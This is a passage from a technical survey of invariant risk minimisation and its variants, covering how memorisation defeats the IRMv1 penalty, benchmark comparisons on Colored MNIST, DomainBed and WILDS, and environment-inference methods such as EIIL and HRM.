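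The result assumes that a suitable data source exists. It must be possible to generate the data quickly without knowing the hidden combination, and to identify the right combination by checking every candidate against a moderate number of examples. But no fast algorithm can be able to find it, even approximately. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this when the group is small enough, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from that belief. They also show that the hidden combination would be easy to find in one simple version of such a source, where each feature's covariance with the label directly reveals its weight in the combination, because averaging the products of features and labels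 would recover those weights.

Comparing covariances across the two environments quickly shows that $W$ is unstable. The hard part of the constructed problem is finding the predictive combination in $Z$, which would be equally hard with a single environment and no spurious feature. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can inherit the difficulty of an ordinary learning problem, but it doesn't show that removing a spurious feature adds any difficulty.

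Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a worst case and list structures that make the search tractable, such as spurious features whose correlations with the label visibly change while those of the stable features do not. Their simulations show a milder gap between what the data allow and what fast methods achieve. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search has only 4,845 subsets to check when selecting 4 of 20 features, but would have more than $10^{42}$ when selecting 40 of 200.

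## How IRM performs in trained networks

The theory so far mostly concerns exact averages or models with a few coefficients. A neural network often has enough parameters to memorise its training set, and memorisation can bring the IRMv1 penalty close to zero without producing invariance. Gradient descent also has to find the network's weights from some starting point, and a bad one can make training fail altogether.

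### How memorisation removes the penalty

For a predictor that outputs $+h$ or $-h$ and is right in a share $q$ of cases, the derivative that IRMv1 squares is $h(\sigma(h) - q)$ under logistic loss. A large network can raise $q$ to 1 on its training data by memorising every exception to whatever rule it uses. The derivative is then

$$h\left(\sigma(h) - 1\right) = -\frac{h}{1+e^{h}},$$

which tends to zero as $h$ grows, because the denominator grows exponentially. The table shows how quickly this happens, using the penalty weight of 91,257 from the Colored MNIST experiment.

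| Output $h$ | Training loss | Squared derivative | Squared derivative times 91,257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 (the peak) | 0.246 | 0.078 | 7,080 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 102 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | $1.7 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ |

None of this depends on which feature the network uses. Suppose a network on Colored MNIST predicts from colour and has memorised the 7,500 training images, out of 50,000, whose colour disagrees with the label. With $h = 10$, its training penalty is negligible because the penalty uses labels that the network has memorised. On new images from the same two environments, it would be right 80% and 90% of the time while giving each guess a probability of 0.99995, so the derivatives would be about 2.0 and 1.0. Its accuracy in the test environment would be 10%.

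The small network in the original experiment reached a training accuracy of only 70.8%, well short of memorising the labels. A larger network trained for longer with ERM at the start could already have memorised them by the time the full penalty takes effect.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the penalty even favours confident separation of the training data. They study linear models on data that a linear model can classify perfectly, and add a small term to the IRMv1 objective that discourages large weights. As this term shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Ordinary logistic loss has the same limit. In their simulations, IRMv1 without the added term also ended very close to this classifier.

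### Why fitting every label can rule out invariance

The main theorem in the same paper covers every learning rule that separates the training data, whatever its objective. In the model behind it, the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input follows

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\left(y\mu_c + \theta_e\, y\mu_s,\; \sigma^2 I\right).$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the stable direction and $\mu_s$, perpendicular to it, is the spurious one. The number $\theta_e$ sets how strongly the spurious direction follows the label in environment $e$. A linear classifier $w$ is wrong with probability

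$$Q\left(\frac{\langle w, \mu_c\rangle + \theta\,\langle w, \mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The robust error is the highest error for any $\theta$ between −1 and 1. If $w$ is at least as closely aligned with $\mu_s$ as with $\mu_c$, some $\theta$ in that range makes the numerator zero, and the classifier does no better than a coin toss.

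The learner gets data from two environments, with $\theta_1 = 1$ and a $\theta_2$ that may be positive, zero or slightly negative. For any two sample sizes above 65 and any sufficiently small required margin, there are problems with more dimensions than examples in which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

- A method that does not insist on fitting every label achieves a robust error as low as desired.
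- A simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data.
- Any learning rule whose classifier separates the training data with the required margin has a robust error of at least one half.

The directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random in the last statement, so a rule cannot succeed by having the right answer built in. An invariant classifier, $w = \mu_c$, does separate the data in these problems, but no algorithm can reliably tell it apart from the many other separators.

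The proof reduces the problem to classifiers of the form $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$, because in high dimensions any part of $w$ outside the span of the examples hardly affects predictions on new data. The noise in different examples is also nearly perpendicular, so whether $w$ fits example $i$ depends mainly on its own weight $\beta_i$. To fit every label, practically every weight must be positive. But to cancel the spurious direction, the total weights $B_1$ and $B_2$ on the two environments must satisfy

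$$\theta_1 B_1 + \theta_2 B_2 = 0.$$

With $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, this requires $B_1 = 0$, which is impossible with positive weights. If the spurious signal is also strong enough relative to the stable one, the remaining spurious part is at least as large as the stable part.

The theorem shows that such problems exist for linear classifiers, but not how common they are among real datasets or deep networks. Its conditions are easiest to meet when one environment is much smaller than the other or when the classifier has a large margin. With balanced environments and a tiny margin, they hold only if $\theta_2$ is not far below zero and the stable signal is much weaker than the spurious one.

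Wald and colleagues avoid the problem by imposing invariance on examples that the first stage of training has not seen:

1. Split the data from each environment in half.
2. Fit a separate classifier to the first half of each environment, without any invariance constraint.
3. Combine the two classifiers with two adjustable weights, and use the second halves to choose weights that satisfy the constraint.

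If $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, subtracting half of the first classifier from the second cancels the spurious direction and keeps half of the stable one. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorise the held-out labels.

In their simulations, Wald and colleagues drew 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, and increased the number of dimensions. In low dimensions, IRMv1, the variance penalty of REx, group DRO and two methods that match features across environments all clearly outperformed ERM. Once there were enough dimensions to fit every training label, their robust accuracy became similar to ERM's, and IRMv1 became almost indistinguishable from ERM. The two-stage method kept its accuracy in high dimensions.

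Wald and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds, using a fairness penalty instead of IRM's. The penalty targeted the gap between the share of waterbirds the model missed on land backgrounds and the share it missed on water backgrounds. They took the 512 outputs of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and expanded them into up to 2,500 random features. With fewer than about 1,000 features, the penalty reduced the gap. Beyond that point, the classifier fitted all 4,795 training images and the penalty no longer helped, while the two-stage method still reduced the gap by 20% on average. Freezing a pretrained network therefore doesn't prevent the penalty from failing if the classifier on top has enough features to fit every label.

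### The starting point and the penalty schedule

The choice of starting weights can make IRM fail well before a network memorises anything. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested nine methods on Colored MNIST, including IRMv1 and REx. They trained each network by ERM for between 0 and 250 epochs, or passes through the data, before switching to the method being tested. They also tried five penalty weights and chose the best weight and stopping time using test accuracy.

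All nine methods failed at every penalty weight when training started from a random initialisation. Some ERM pretraining helped, but the best amount differed between methods, and too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. These results fit the barrier described earlier, where a heavy penalty traps a network whose outputs start near zero. Too much pretraining may do harm because the network learns colour too thoroughly or memorises labels.

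Networks can also fail when they start from the right solution. In a second experiment, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou trained a network on images without colour, so that it began with the right solution. They then continued training on the coloured images with six of the methods, each at the largest penalty weight in its range. Test accuracy fell as the networks drifted towards using colour. They suggest that the penalties were too weak, or that the constraints allowed spurious solutions. The digits in Colored MNIST are too noisy to allow the extra solutions that Kamath and colleagues found for IRMv1. In the two-feature model, a penalty weight of 100,000 would allow a colour coefficient of only about 0.002. Finite-sample effects therefore probably contribute to the drift.

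Their remedy is to give the network several useful features before applying any penalty. The procedure, which they nickname Bonsai, works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, stopping before it overfits.
2. Divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network to keep the loss low on both subsets, by always minimising the larger of the two losses.
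4. If more features are needed, split the data again by the new network's errors and repeat.
5. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, with a separate linear output for each.

On Colored MNIST, the first network mainly learns colour, so colour is misleading for most of the examples it gets wrong. A second network cannot do well on both subsets using colour alone, so it has to learn something about the digit. The final representation contains both features, and a simple classifier can use either. The table shows test accuracy, again with settings chosen on the test set.

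| Method | Random start | After ERM pretraining | Bonsai, further trained | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Gradient matching (IGA) | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |

A network trained without colour reached 72.1%. For IRMv1, the frozen representation beats well-tuned ERM pretraining by only one point, and training the representation further makes the result worse. The larger benefit is reliability. On the frozen features, five of the six methods tested came within a point of 70%, with no need to guess the right number of pretraining epochs. The exception was a method based on calibration. ERM still relies on colour when trained on those features, so the invariance penalty does help in this experiment.

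Batch size also affects the result. Most later work followed the original experiment in using every training image at every step. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, compared this with batches of 1,024 images for seven methods. With the smaller batches, the methods' average accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and IRMv1's rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. Three techniques designed for large batches helped less than reducing the batch size. A smaller batch makes the squared derivative too large on average, as calculated earlier, but it also adds randomness that can help gradient descent leave a poor solution.

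These accuracies are averages over 19 test environments, in which colour disagrees with the label between 5% and 95% of the time. Results from a single environment can be misleading. The game-based method described below scored higher than IRMv1 at 90% disagreement, the usual test, but lower when disagreement was below 40%. A method can score well at 90% by learning to use colour backwards, which a fully invariant predictor would not do.

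### Variants and the faults they address

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, by Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), replaces the difficult two-level optimisation with a game. Each environment gets its own classifier $w^e$, but every prediction uses the average of these classifiers. The algorithm adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to lower its own environment's risk while the others stay fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one classifier alone cannot lower its environment's risk.

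The average classifier must be invariant at an equilibrium. The algorithm can turn the average into any classifier by changing $w^1$ alone. At an equilibrium, no such change lowers the risk in the first environment, so the average is already optimal there. The same holds for the other environments. The argument only needs a family of classifiers that is closed under addition and scaling, so it covers many nonlinear classifiers, whereas IRMv1 tests only a linear one.

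The game rejects colour, a spurious feature, because its best multiplier is 1.39 in one training environment of Colored MNIST and 2.20 in the other. In each round, $w^2$ must increase by 1.62 to raise the average from 1.39 to 2.20, and $w^1$ must decrease by 1.62 to bring it back. The two classifiers move apart by the same amount every round and never settle. The best multiplier for the digit is 1.10 in both environments, so the adjustments stop at once. The equivalence therefore describes where the process can stop, but does not guarantee that it will stop in practice.

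Ahuja and colleagues report that the game achieves accuracy similar to or better than IRMv1's, with much less variation between runs. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues later found that it scored slightly below IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, at 67.7% against 68.3%. They also propose BLOC-IRM, a modified version that produces a single classifier. It fits one classifier per environment, averages them, and adds a penalty if the average is not close to optimal in each environment.

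Bayesian IRM and sparse IRM address overfitting. IRMv1 tests whether one classifier is optimal for the training examples, and with few examples that test can be unreliable. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) explains how Bayesian IRM replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution over classifiers, whose spread reflects the uncertainty from a small sample. If the features are invariant, this distribution should be the same in every environment. Sparse IRM favours sparse models, which have less capacity to fit exceptions.

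Bayesian IRM and sparse IRM help most in wide networks, where overfitting should be worst. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues widened the hidden layers of the Colored MNIST network beyond the usual 390 units, and the accuracy of nearly all methods fell. At 800 units or more, Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and BLOC-IRM held up best. At the usual width, Bayesian and sparse IRM beat IRMv1 by only 0.4 and 0.5 points.

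Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, address the predictors that pass the IRMv1 test without being invariant. Write $o$ for the model's output. With squared loss, the IRMv1 condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_e[o\,y] = \mathbb{E}_e[o^2] \quad \text{for each environment } e.$$

Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so the condition does not make any quantity equal across environments. Huh and Baidya instead require the average output for each label to be the same everywhere. Their practical version, MRI-v1, asks only that

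$$\mathbb{E}_{1}[o\,y] = \mathbb{E}_{2}[o\,y].$$

In the two-feature model, the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and this average equals $w_1\rho + w_2\kappa_e$, where $\kappa_e$ is the spurious feature's correlation with the label. The two averages are equal only if $w_2 = 0$. The extra IRMv1 solution found earlier, with weights of 0.625 and 0.331, gives averages that differ by 0.033, so it violates the MRI-v1 constraint. The constraint is also linear in the weights, so a linear model with squared loss has a single best solution. Huh and Baidya prove more generally that MRI-v1 removes all $d_s$ spurious dimensions in a linear problem if there are more than $d_s$ environments and they differ in enough directions.

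The proof assumes that the labels and stable features vary together in the same way in every environment. In the rainfall example, the average product of rainfall and river level is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 rejects rainfall, and the most accurate linear predictor that satisfies its constraint always outputs zero. Matching features separately for each label also rejects rainfall.

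Huh and Baidya also change the training procedure by adding a second term to the penalty. The term's multiplier accumulates any constraint violation that remains after each step, so a penalty weight of about 10 can be enough. They report that MRI-v1 clearly outperformed IRMv1 on image tasks and came close to the best possible accuracy on new environments.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) adds to earlier criticism of the original penalty. It concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits because it relies on spurious features.

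The broadest comparison of these variants again comes from Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 on several datasets. In Colored Object they tied colour to the type of object and varied the strength of the link. In CelebA the task was to recognise smiling, with hair colour as the spurious feature. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. The table gives average accuracy across test environments.

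| Method | Colored Object | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.1% | 72.4% | 70.0% | 63.2% |
| IRMv1 | 64.4% | 72.5% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| IRM Games | 62.9% | 72.2% | 68.1% | 62.3% |
| REx | 63.4% | 72.3% | 69.4% | 63.2% |
| Bayesian IRM | 65.1% | 72.9% | 69.3% | 63.3% |
| Sparse IRM | 65.0% | 72.4% | 69.5% | 62.9% |
| *Fishr* | 64.1% | 72.9% | 70.2% | 63.4% |
| BLOC-IRM | 66.0% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 63.6% |

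IRM's gain over ERM depends much more on the dataset than on the variant. On Colored Object, every variant beats ERM by more than 20 points. On the other three datasets, the best variant leads ERM by one point or less, and standard deviations over ten runs are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 points. BLOC-IRM scores highest on every dataset, but its inventors ran the comparison.

### DomainBed, WILDS and the choice of settings

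The best-known challenge to IRM came from DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). It trains each method on all but one of a dataset's environments and tests it on the one left out, using datasets such as PACS and VLCS. No method clearly beat a carefully tuned ERM baseline. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, a defence of IRM, accepts that ERM remained the state of the art on DomainBed when researchers selected models with enough care.

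Selection matters because the penalty weight, training time and other settings can change a method's ranking. DomainBed reports results under three rules:

- **Training environments.** Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- **Leave one environment out.** Hold out each training environment in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings that do best on average on the ones held out.
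- **Test environment.** Choose the settings with labelled examples from the test environment, as in the original search on Colored MNIST.

Kamath and colleagues used networks trained with squared loss to examine model selection on Colored MNIST without the test environment. IRMv1 could reach a much lower test loss than ERM, but choosing by training performance would have picked a network that did notably worse at test than always outputting zero.

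WILDS, a collection of datasets with real differences between environments (Koh and colleagues, 2021), fixes the selection rules in advance. In its Camelyon17 task, a model must detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, whose equipment and procedures may differ. Three hospitals supply 302,436 training images and a fourth supplies 85,054 test images. Researchers choose settings using either 33,560 held-out images from the training hospitals or 34,904 images from the fifth hospital.

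Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou followed these rules with DenseNet121, a 121-layer image network. The table gives mean test accuracy and standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | Settings chosen on training hospitals | Settings chosen on the fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% ± 9.8 | 70.2% ± 8.7 |
| IRMv1 after ERM pretraining | 68.6% ± 6.8 | 68.5% ± 6.2 |
| ERM on frozen Bonsai features | 78.2% ± 2.6 | 78.6% ± 2.6 |
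| IRMv1 on frozen Bonsai features | 78.0% ± 2.1 | 79.1% ± 2.1 |

With ordinary features, IRMv1 is two points ahead of ERM under one rule and nearly two points behind under the other, and both differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. Its accuracy also changes erratically with the penalty weight. Frozen Bonsai features raise accuracy by roughly eight to twelve points and make the runs much more consistent. ERM gains about as much as IRMv1, so the improvement comes from the representation, and the invariance penalty adds nothing measurable.

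A third round of feature discovery lowered ERM's accuracy on the frozen representation to about 73% under either rule. The network from that round reached only 61.8% accuracy by itself, and the final network had to fit the added features into a representation of the same size as before.

### Whether the benchmarks test what IRM removes

Defenders of IRM reply that many of these benchmarks do not suit it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* makes this case through a dialogue between two students. One argues that IRM has an advantage when the relation between the full input and the label varies a lot between environments, but not when only the distribution of inputs changes. The student adds that IRM must also be able to find a representation whose relation to the label is stable. In the paper's experiments, IRM did better than ERM on all but one dataset, including those in which a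 hidden common cause produced the spurious correlation.

PACS seems to fit this explanation. A dog is labelled as a dog in both photographs and sketches, and each style contains every class. Style changes the input's appearance, but there is little reason to expect it to reverse the relation between a cue and the label. A better representation of dogs may therefore help more than an invariance constraint.

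The comparison by Zhang, Sharma and colleagues supports IRM's defenders on datasets where the experimenters controlled the spurious correlation. IRMv1 beat ERM by 23 points on Colored Object and by 21 on CIFAR-MNIST, where the spurious feature is a digit shown alongside a photograph of an object. It lost to ERM by 1.0 point on PACS and 0.5 on VLCS.

On CelebA, the experimenters also varied the strength of the spurious correlation, but IRMv1 gained only 0.1 points. This may be because ERM had not relied heavily on hair colour. Its accuracy differed by 10.7 points between the best and worst test environments, compared with 86.4 on Colored Object. But IRMv1 reduced the difference only to 10.2 points, so it left most of the existing problem in place. A varying spurious correlation is therefore not enough for IRM to help noticeably.

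Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou also tested whether IRM helps only when the spurious feature is the better predictor in training. They changed the noise in Colored MNIST so that the digit predicted the label better than the colour did. On frozen Bonsai features, ERM reached 71.7% at test and IRMv1 reached 80.3%. IRM still helped, but its advantage shrank from 34 points to about 9. The gain from IRM therefore depends on how much ERM relies on the unstable feature, as well as on how much that feature's relation to the label varies.

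The defence also has a drawback for users, because nobody knows in advance whether the environments in a real dataset vary the correlation that matters. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the diversity of the environments before blaming the algorithm for a failure. Their 2026 paper still describes the experimental results for invariant methods as mixed.

The networks in these comparisons, from a small digit classifier to DenseNet121, are also tiny by 2026 standards. A large pretrained model may already represent the stable features that Bonsai has to construct, so a small classifier on top of a frozen model would be a natural place to try IRM. But a large model also has more features it can use to fit every training label, and the Waterbirds experiment suggests that an invariance penalty on those same labels would then have little effect. Applying the penalty to held-out examples, as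 the two-stage method does, is more promising, though that method's guarantee so far covers only the linear model with two environments.

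## Inferring environments from a biased model

If the data have been pooled, someone must divide them into environments again before applying IRM. Creager and colleagues proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which creates environment labels from the errors of an ordinary model. A network that has learned a spurious feature does well on examples where the feature agrees with the label and badly on the rest, so its errors indicate which group an example belongs to.

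### Searching for the worst split

IRMv1 takes the environments as given and looks for a model with a small penalty. EIIL first takes a model as given and looks for environments that make its penalty large:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first environment, and $1-q_i$ of belonging to the second. The starting values are random.
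3. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent until the frozen model's penalty is as large as possible.
4. Assign each example to an environment by a random draw with its own probability.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, using IRM, group DRO or another method that needs environment labels.

The soft assignments in the second step make the search possible, because a gradient can change a probability gradually but cannot move an example from one set to another. With $q_i(e)$ for the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$, the risk there becomes

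$$\tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i),$$

and the search maximises

$$\sum_{e=1}^{2} \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi, q) \right\|.$$

The search has as many unknowns as there are training examples. On Colored MNIST it took 10,000 steps, and ten complete runs took 6.6 minutes, compared with 2.2 minutes for IRM alone. The proportion of time added is much smaller for large networks, and on Waterbirds the search added about 0.4% to a training time of 4.7 hours. Creager and colleagues also tried updating the model and the environments in turn, but found no benefit.

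### The best split of Colored MNIST

In the pooled training images of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Suppose the reference model uses only colour. As calculated earlier, ERM then gives it an output of $h = 1.73$ in favour of the label that the colour indicates. Each image contributes its own derivative to the penalty:

- If colour agrees with the label, the derivative is $h(\sigma(h) - 1) \approx -0.26$.
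- If colour disagrees with the label, the derivative is $h\,\sigma(h) \approx 1.47$.

These derivatives average to zero over the whole pool, because ERM has already found the best scale for the output. The search maximises the penalty by putting all the negative derivatives in one environment and all the positive ones in the other. The first environment then holds the 42,500 images whose colour agrees with the label, and the second holds the 7,500 whose colour disagrees.

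Colour now predicts the label perfectly in the first environment and is always wrong in the second. The digit still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, because the procedure that swapped the colours ignored the digit. Creager and colleagues prove more generally that, for binary features, if a reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether that feature agrees with the label violates invariance as strongly as possible.

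They measure the violation with the sufficiency gap, which is the average difference between environments in the expected label at a given model output. The table compares three ways of splitting the images. Its last column gives the sum of squared derivatives for the colour model, each averaged within its environment.

| Split | Label is 1 when colour is red | Label is 1 when digit is 5–9 | Sufficiency gap of colour | Penalty of colour model |
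|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Colour agrees or disagrees | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | 1 | 2.24 |
| By class label | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 |

The original environments provide only a weak contrast because both consist mostly of images whose colour agrees with the label. Separating these images from those whose colour disagrees with the label raises the penalty about 150-fold.

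The new split also changes the ordinary loss. IRMv1 gives the environments equal weight, so each of the 7,500 disagreeing images counts 5.7 times as much as an agreeing one. With these weights, colour agrees with the label half the time and carries no information about it. The digit predictor therefore has the lowest loss even with a penalty weight of zero. In the original environments, the penalty weight had to exceed about 62 before the digit predictor did better than the pooled optimum.

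### Why splitting by class label looks just as good

Creager and colleagues also give a faster version of the search. It bins examples by the reference model's output and, within each bin, puts those with label 1 in one environment and those with label 0 in the other. The average label in every bin is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, which is the largest possible difference.

This rule doesn't determine how to combine the bins. The colour model gives two bins, one for red images and one for green. If the red images with label 1 are grouped with the green images with label 0, the result is the split by agreement. If they are grouped with the green images with label 1, the result is a split by class label. The sufficiency gap of colour is 1 in both cases.

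But the split by class label is useless for invariant learning. All the labels in one environment are 1 and all those in the other are 0, so neither the digit nor any other feature has a stable relation to the label.

The paper presents the class split as a simple way to maximise the violation, and mentions in a footnote that other solutions exist. Its appendix adds that the class split also maximises the softened IRMv1 penalty. But the proof squares each bin's derivative before summing, whereas IRMv1 sums the derivatives first, so they can cancel. With the colour model, the derivatives cancel exactly because each class contains 85% agreeing and 15% disagreeing images. The class split therefore has a penalty of zero, and the gradient search would not select it in this example.

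The experiments also mostly avoided the problem. On Colored MNIST, the reference model was so confident that only two bins contained images, and the fast version separated the images the model classified correctly from those it got wrong. For a model that predicts from colour, this is the same as splitting the images by whether their colour agrees with their label. The fast version reached 69.0% test accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the gradient search.

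Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, use two conditions from earlier work that distinguish a useful split from a useless one. Write $X_c$ for the stable features, $X_v$ for the spurious ones, $E$ for the inferred environment and $H$ for conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains. The conditions are

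$$H(Y \mid X_c) = H(Y \mid X_c, E), \qquad H(Y \mid X_v) - H(Y \mid X_v, E) > 0.$$

The environment must add no information about the label once the stable features are known, but it must add some when only the spurious features are known. On Colored MNIST, knowing the digit leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label. Splitting by agreement leaves this unchanged, but splitting by class reduces it to zero and so violates the first condition. Knowing the colour leaves 0.61 bits, which splitting by agreement reduces to zero and the original environments reduce by only 0.014 bits. A method without bias labels cannot check the first condition directly because it doesn't know which features are stable.

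### EIIL's results

Creager and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The last column of the table gives the result of a method that used the environment or group labels supplied with the data.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
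| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | – |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the original environments, although the standard deviations over ten runs were 2.7 and 2.3 points. Replacing the reference model with a rule that used only colour gave 68.0%, so a split based more purely on colour would probably not have helped. A network trained on greyscale images reached 72.6%. EIIL needed no environment labels, but it used the standard IRM settings and so still benefited from the earlier search on the test environment.

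The 18-point gain on Waterbirds came with a drop of only 0.4 points in average accuracy. Most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land ended up in the same inferred environment, as intended. Creager and colleagues used group DRO for the final stage and settings that earlier researchers had chosen using the balanced validation set. They trained the reference model for one pass through the data, because longer training made the results worse. They suspect that networks learn the background first and the birds later, so a well-trained model's errors are less informative about the background.

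CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and ERM does badly on comments that mention certain identity groups. The 5.4-point gain there is weaker evidence for environment inference than it appears. The researchers chose the reference model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which led them to a constant classifier that gave every comment the same label. Its errors were all the comments of the other class, so EIIL had split the data by class label. IRM could have learned nothing from this split, but group DRO can use it to avoid neglecting the rarer class. The 67.0% therefore comes from balancing the classes. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) later reported 66.6% on CivilComments for group DRO on class labels and 67.2% for ERM, so even the gain over ERM may depend on the baseline.

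Adult-Confounded is a resampled set of US census records in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the training data, 94% of the men and 6% of the women have high incomes, and the test data reverse these shares. Creager and colleagues tried 20 random settings of each method and kept the one with the best test accuracy, so the absolute numbers are optimistic. They also tested which parts of EIIL mattered:

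| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inferred environments with the IRMv1 penalty | 79.8% |
| Inferred environments without the penalty | 69.2% |
| Random environments with the penalty | 17.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from splitting the data and weighting the two parts equally, so EIIL is closely related to methods that give more weight to the examples a first model gets wrong. The penalty still adds more than ten points.

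### When the reference model learns the stable feature

EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this requirement on Colored MNIST. They kept the share of pooled training images whose colour did not match the label at 15% and varied the share of flipped labels, which controls whether the digit or the colour is the better predictor.

| Share of flipped labels | Result |
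|---|---|
| Above 20% | EIIL matches or beats IRM with the original environments |
| 10% to 20% | EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| Below 10% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

With few flipped labels, ERM learns mainly the digit, and EIIL then favours colour over the digit. Suppose 5% of the labels are flipped and the reference model uses only the digit. The split puts images whose digit agrees with the label in one environment and those whose digit disagrees in the other, while colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both. An invariant learner would discard the digit and keep the colour, and its accuracy would fall to 10% when the colours reverse. EIIL did well at every noise level with a hand-coded colour model as the reference, which confirms that the reference model caused the failure.

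A regression experiment gave the same result. Creager and colleagues built reference models with different mixtures of the causal and the spurious feature, and EIIL found useful environments only when the spurious feature dominated.

A user therefore has to know how long to train the reference model, and ordinary validation accuracy can be a misleading guide. Huang and colleagues ran EIIL on Waterbirds with reference models trained for 100 and 500 steps. The 500-step model scored slightly higher on validation data, at 95.8% against 94.7%, but led to worse results on the test groups. In their main comparison, EIIL reached 68.6% on waterbirds on land, below ERM's 72.8%. The 18-point gain disappeared in this comparison, which used a smaller network than the original experiment and settings chosen on held-out images from the same distribution as the training data.

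### Clustering examples by how their features relate to the label

One way to avoid a biased reference model is to look for groups of examples in which the same features predict different labels. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) finds these groups by clustering, and repeats the clustering as it learns which features are stable.

They motivate the method with an example in which hand-made environments are too coarse. Photographs of cats and dogs vary in their background and in the photographer's signature. In both environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs on grass. The signature "Irma" appears on 90% of the cats in the first environment and 10% in the second. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is an unstable feature, but not that the background is. Dividing each environment into photographs with the usual background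 and photographs with the unusual one would show that the background is unstable too.

The method, heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), assumes that the data come from $K$ groups, each with its own regression of the label on the unstable features $\Psi$:

$$P_j(Y \mid \Psi) = \mathcal{N}\left(f_j(\Psi), \sigma^2\right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

It then alternates between two stages:

1. Estimate the $K$ regressions and each example's probability of belonging to each group, and use these probabilities to assign examples to environments.
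2. Find the features whose relation to the label is the same in all these environments, and treat the remaining features as $\Psi$ in the next round.

In the first round, all features count as unstable. Suppose $y = x$ in half the records and $y = -x$ in the other half, apart from a little noise. A single regression would find no relation, but fitting two regressions recovers both lines. The second stage gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, so identifying the stable features more accurately leaves a cleaner set of unstable ones for the next clustering.

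Clustering can also find groups that don't exist. If the assumed noise $\sigma$ is smaller than the actual noise, two parallel lines fit the data better than one, and the method separates examples with high labels from those with low labels. This is a milder form of the split by class label.

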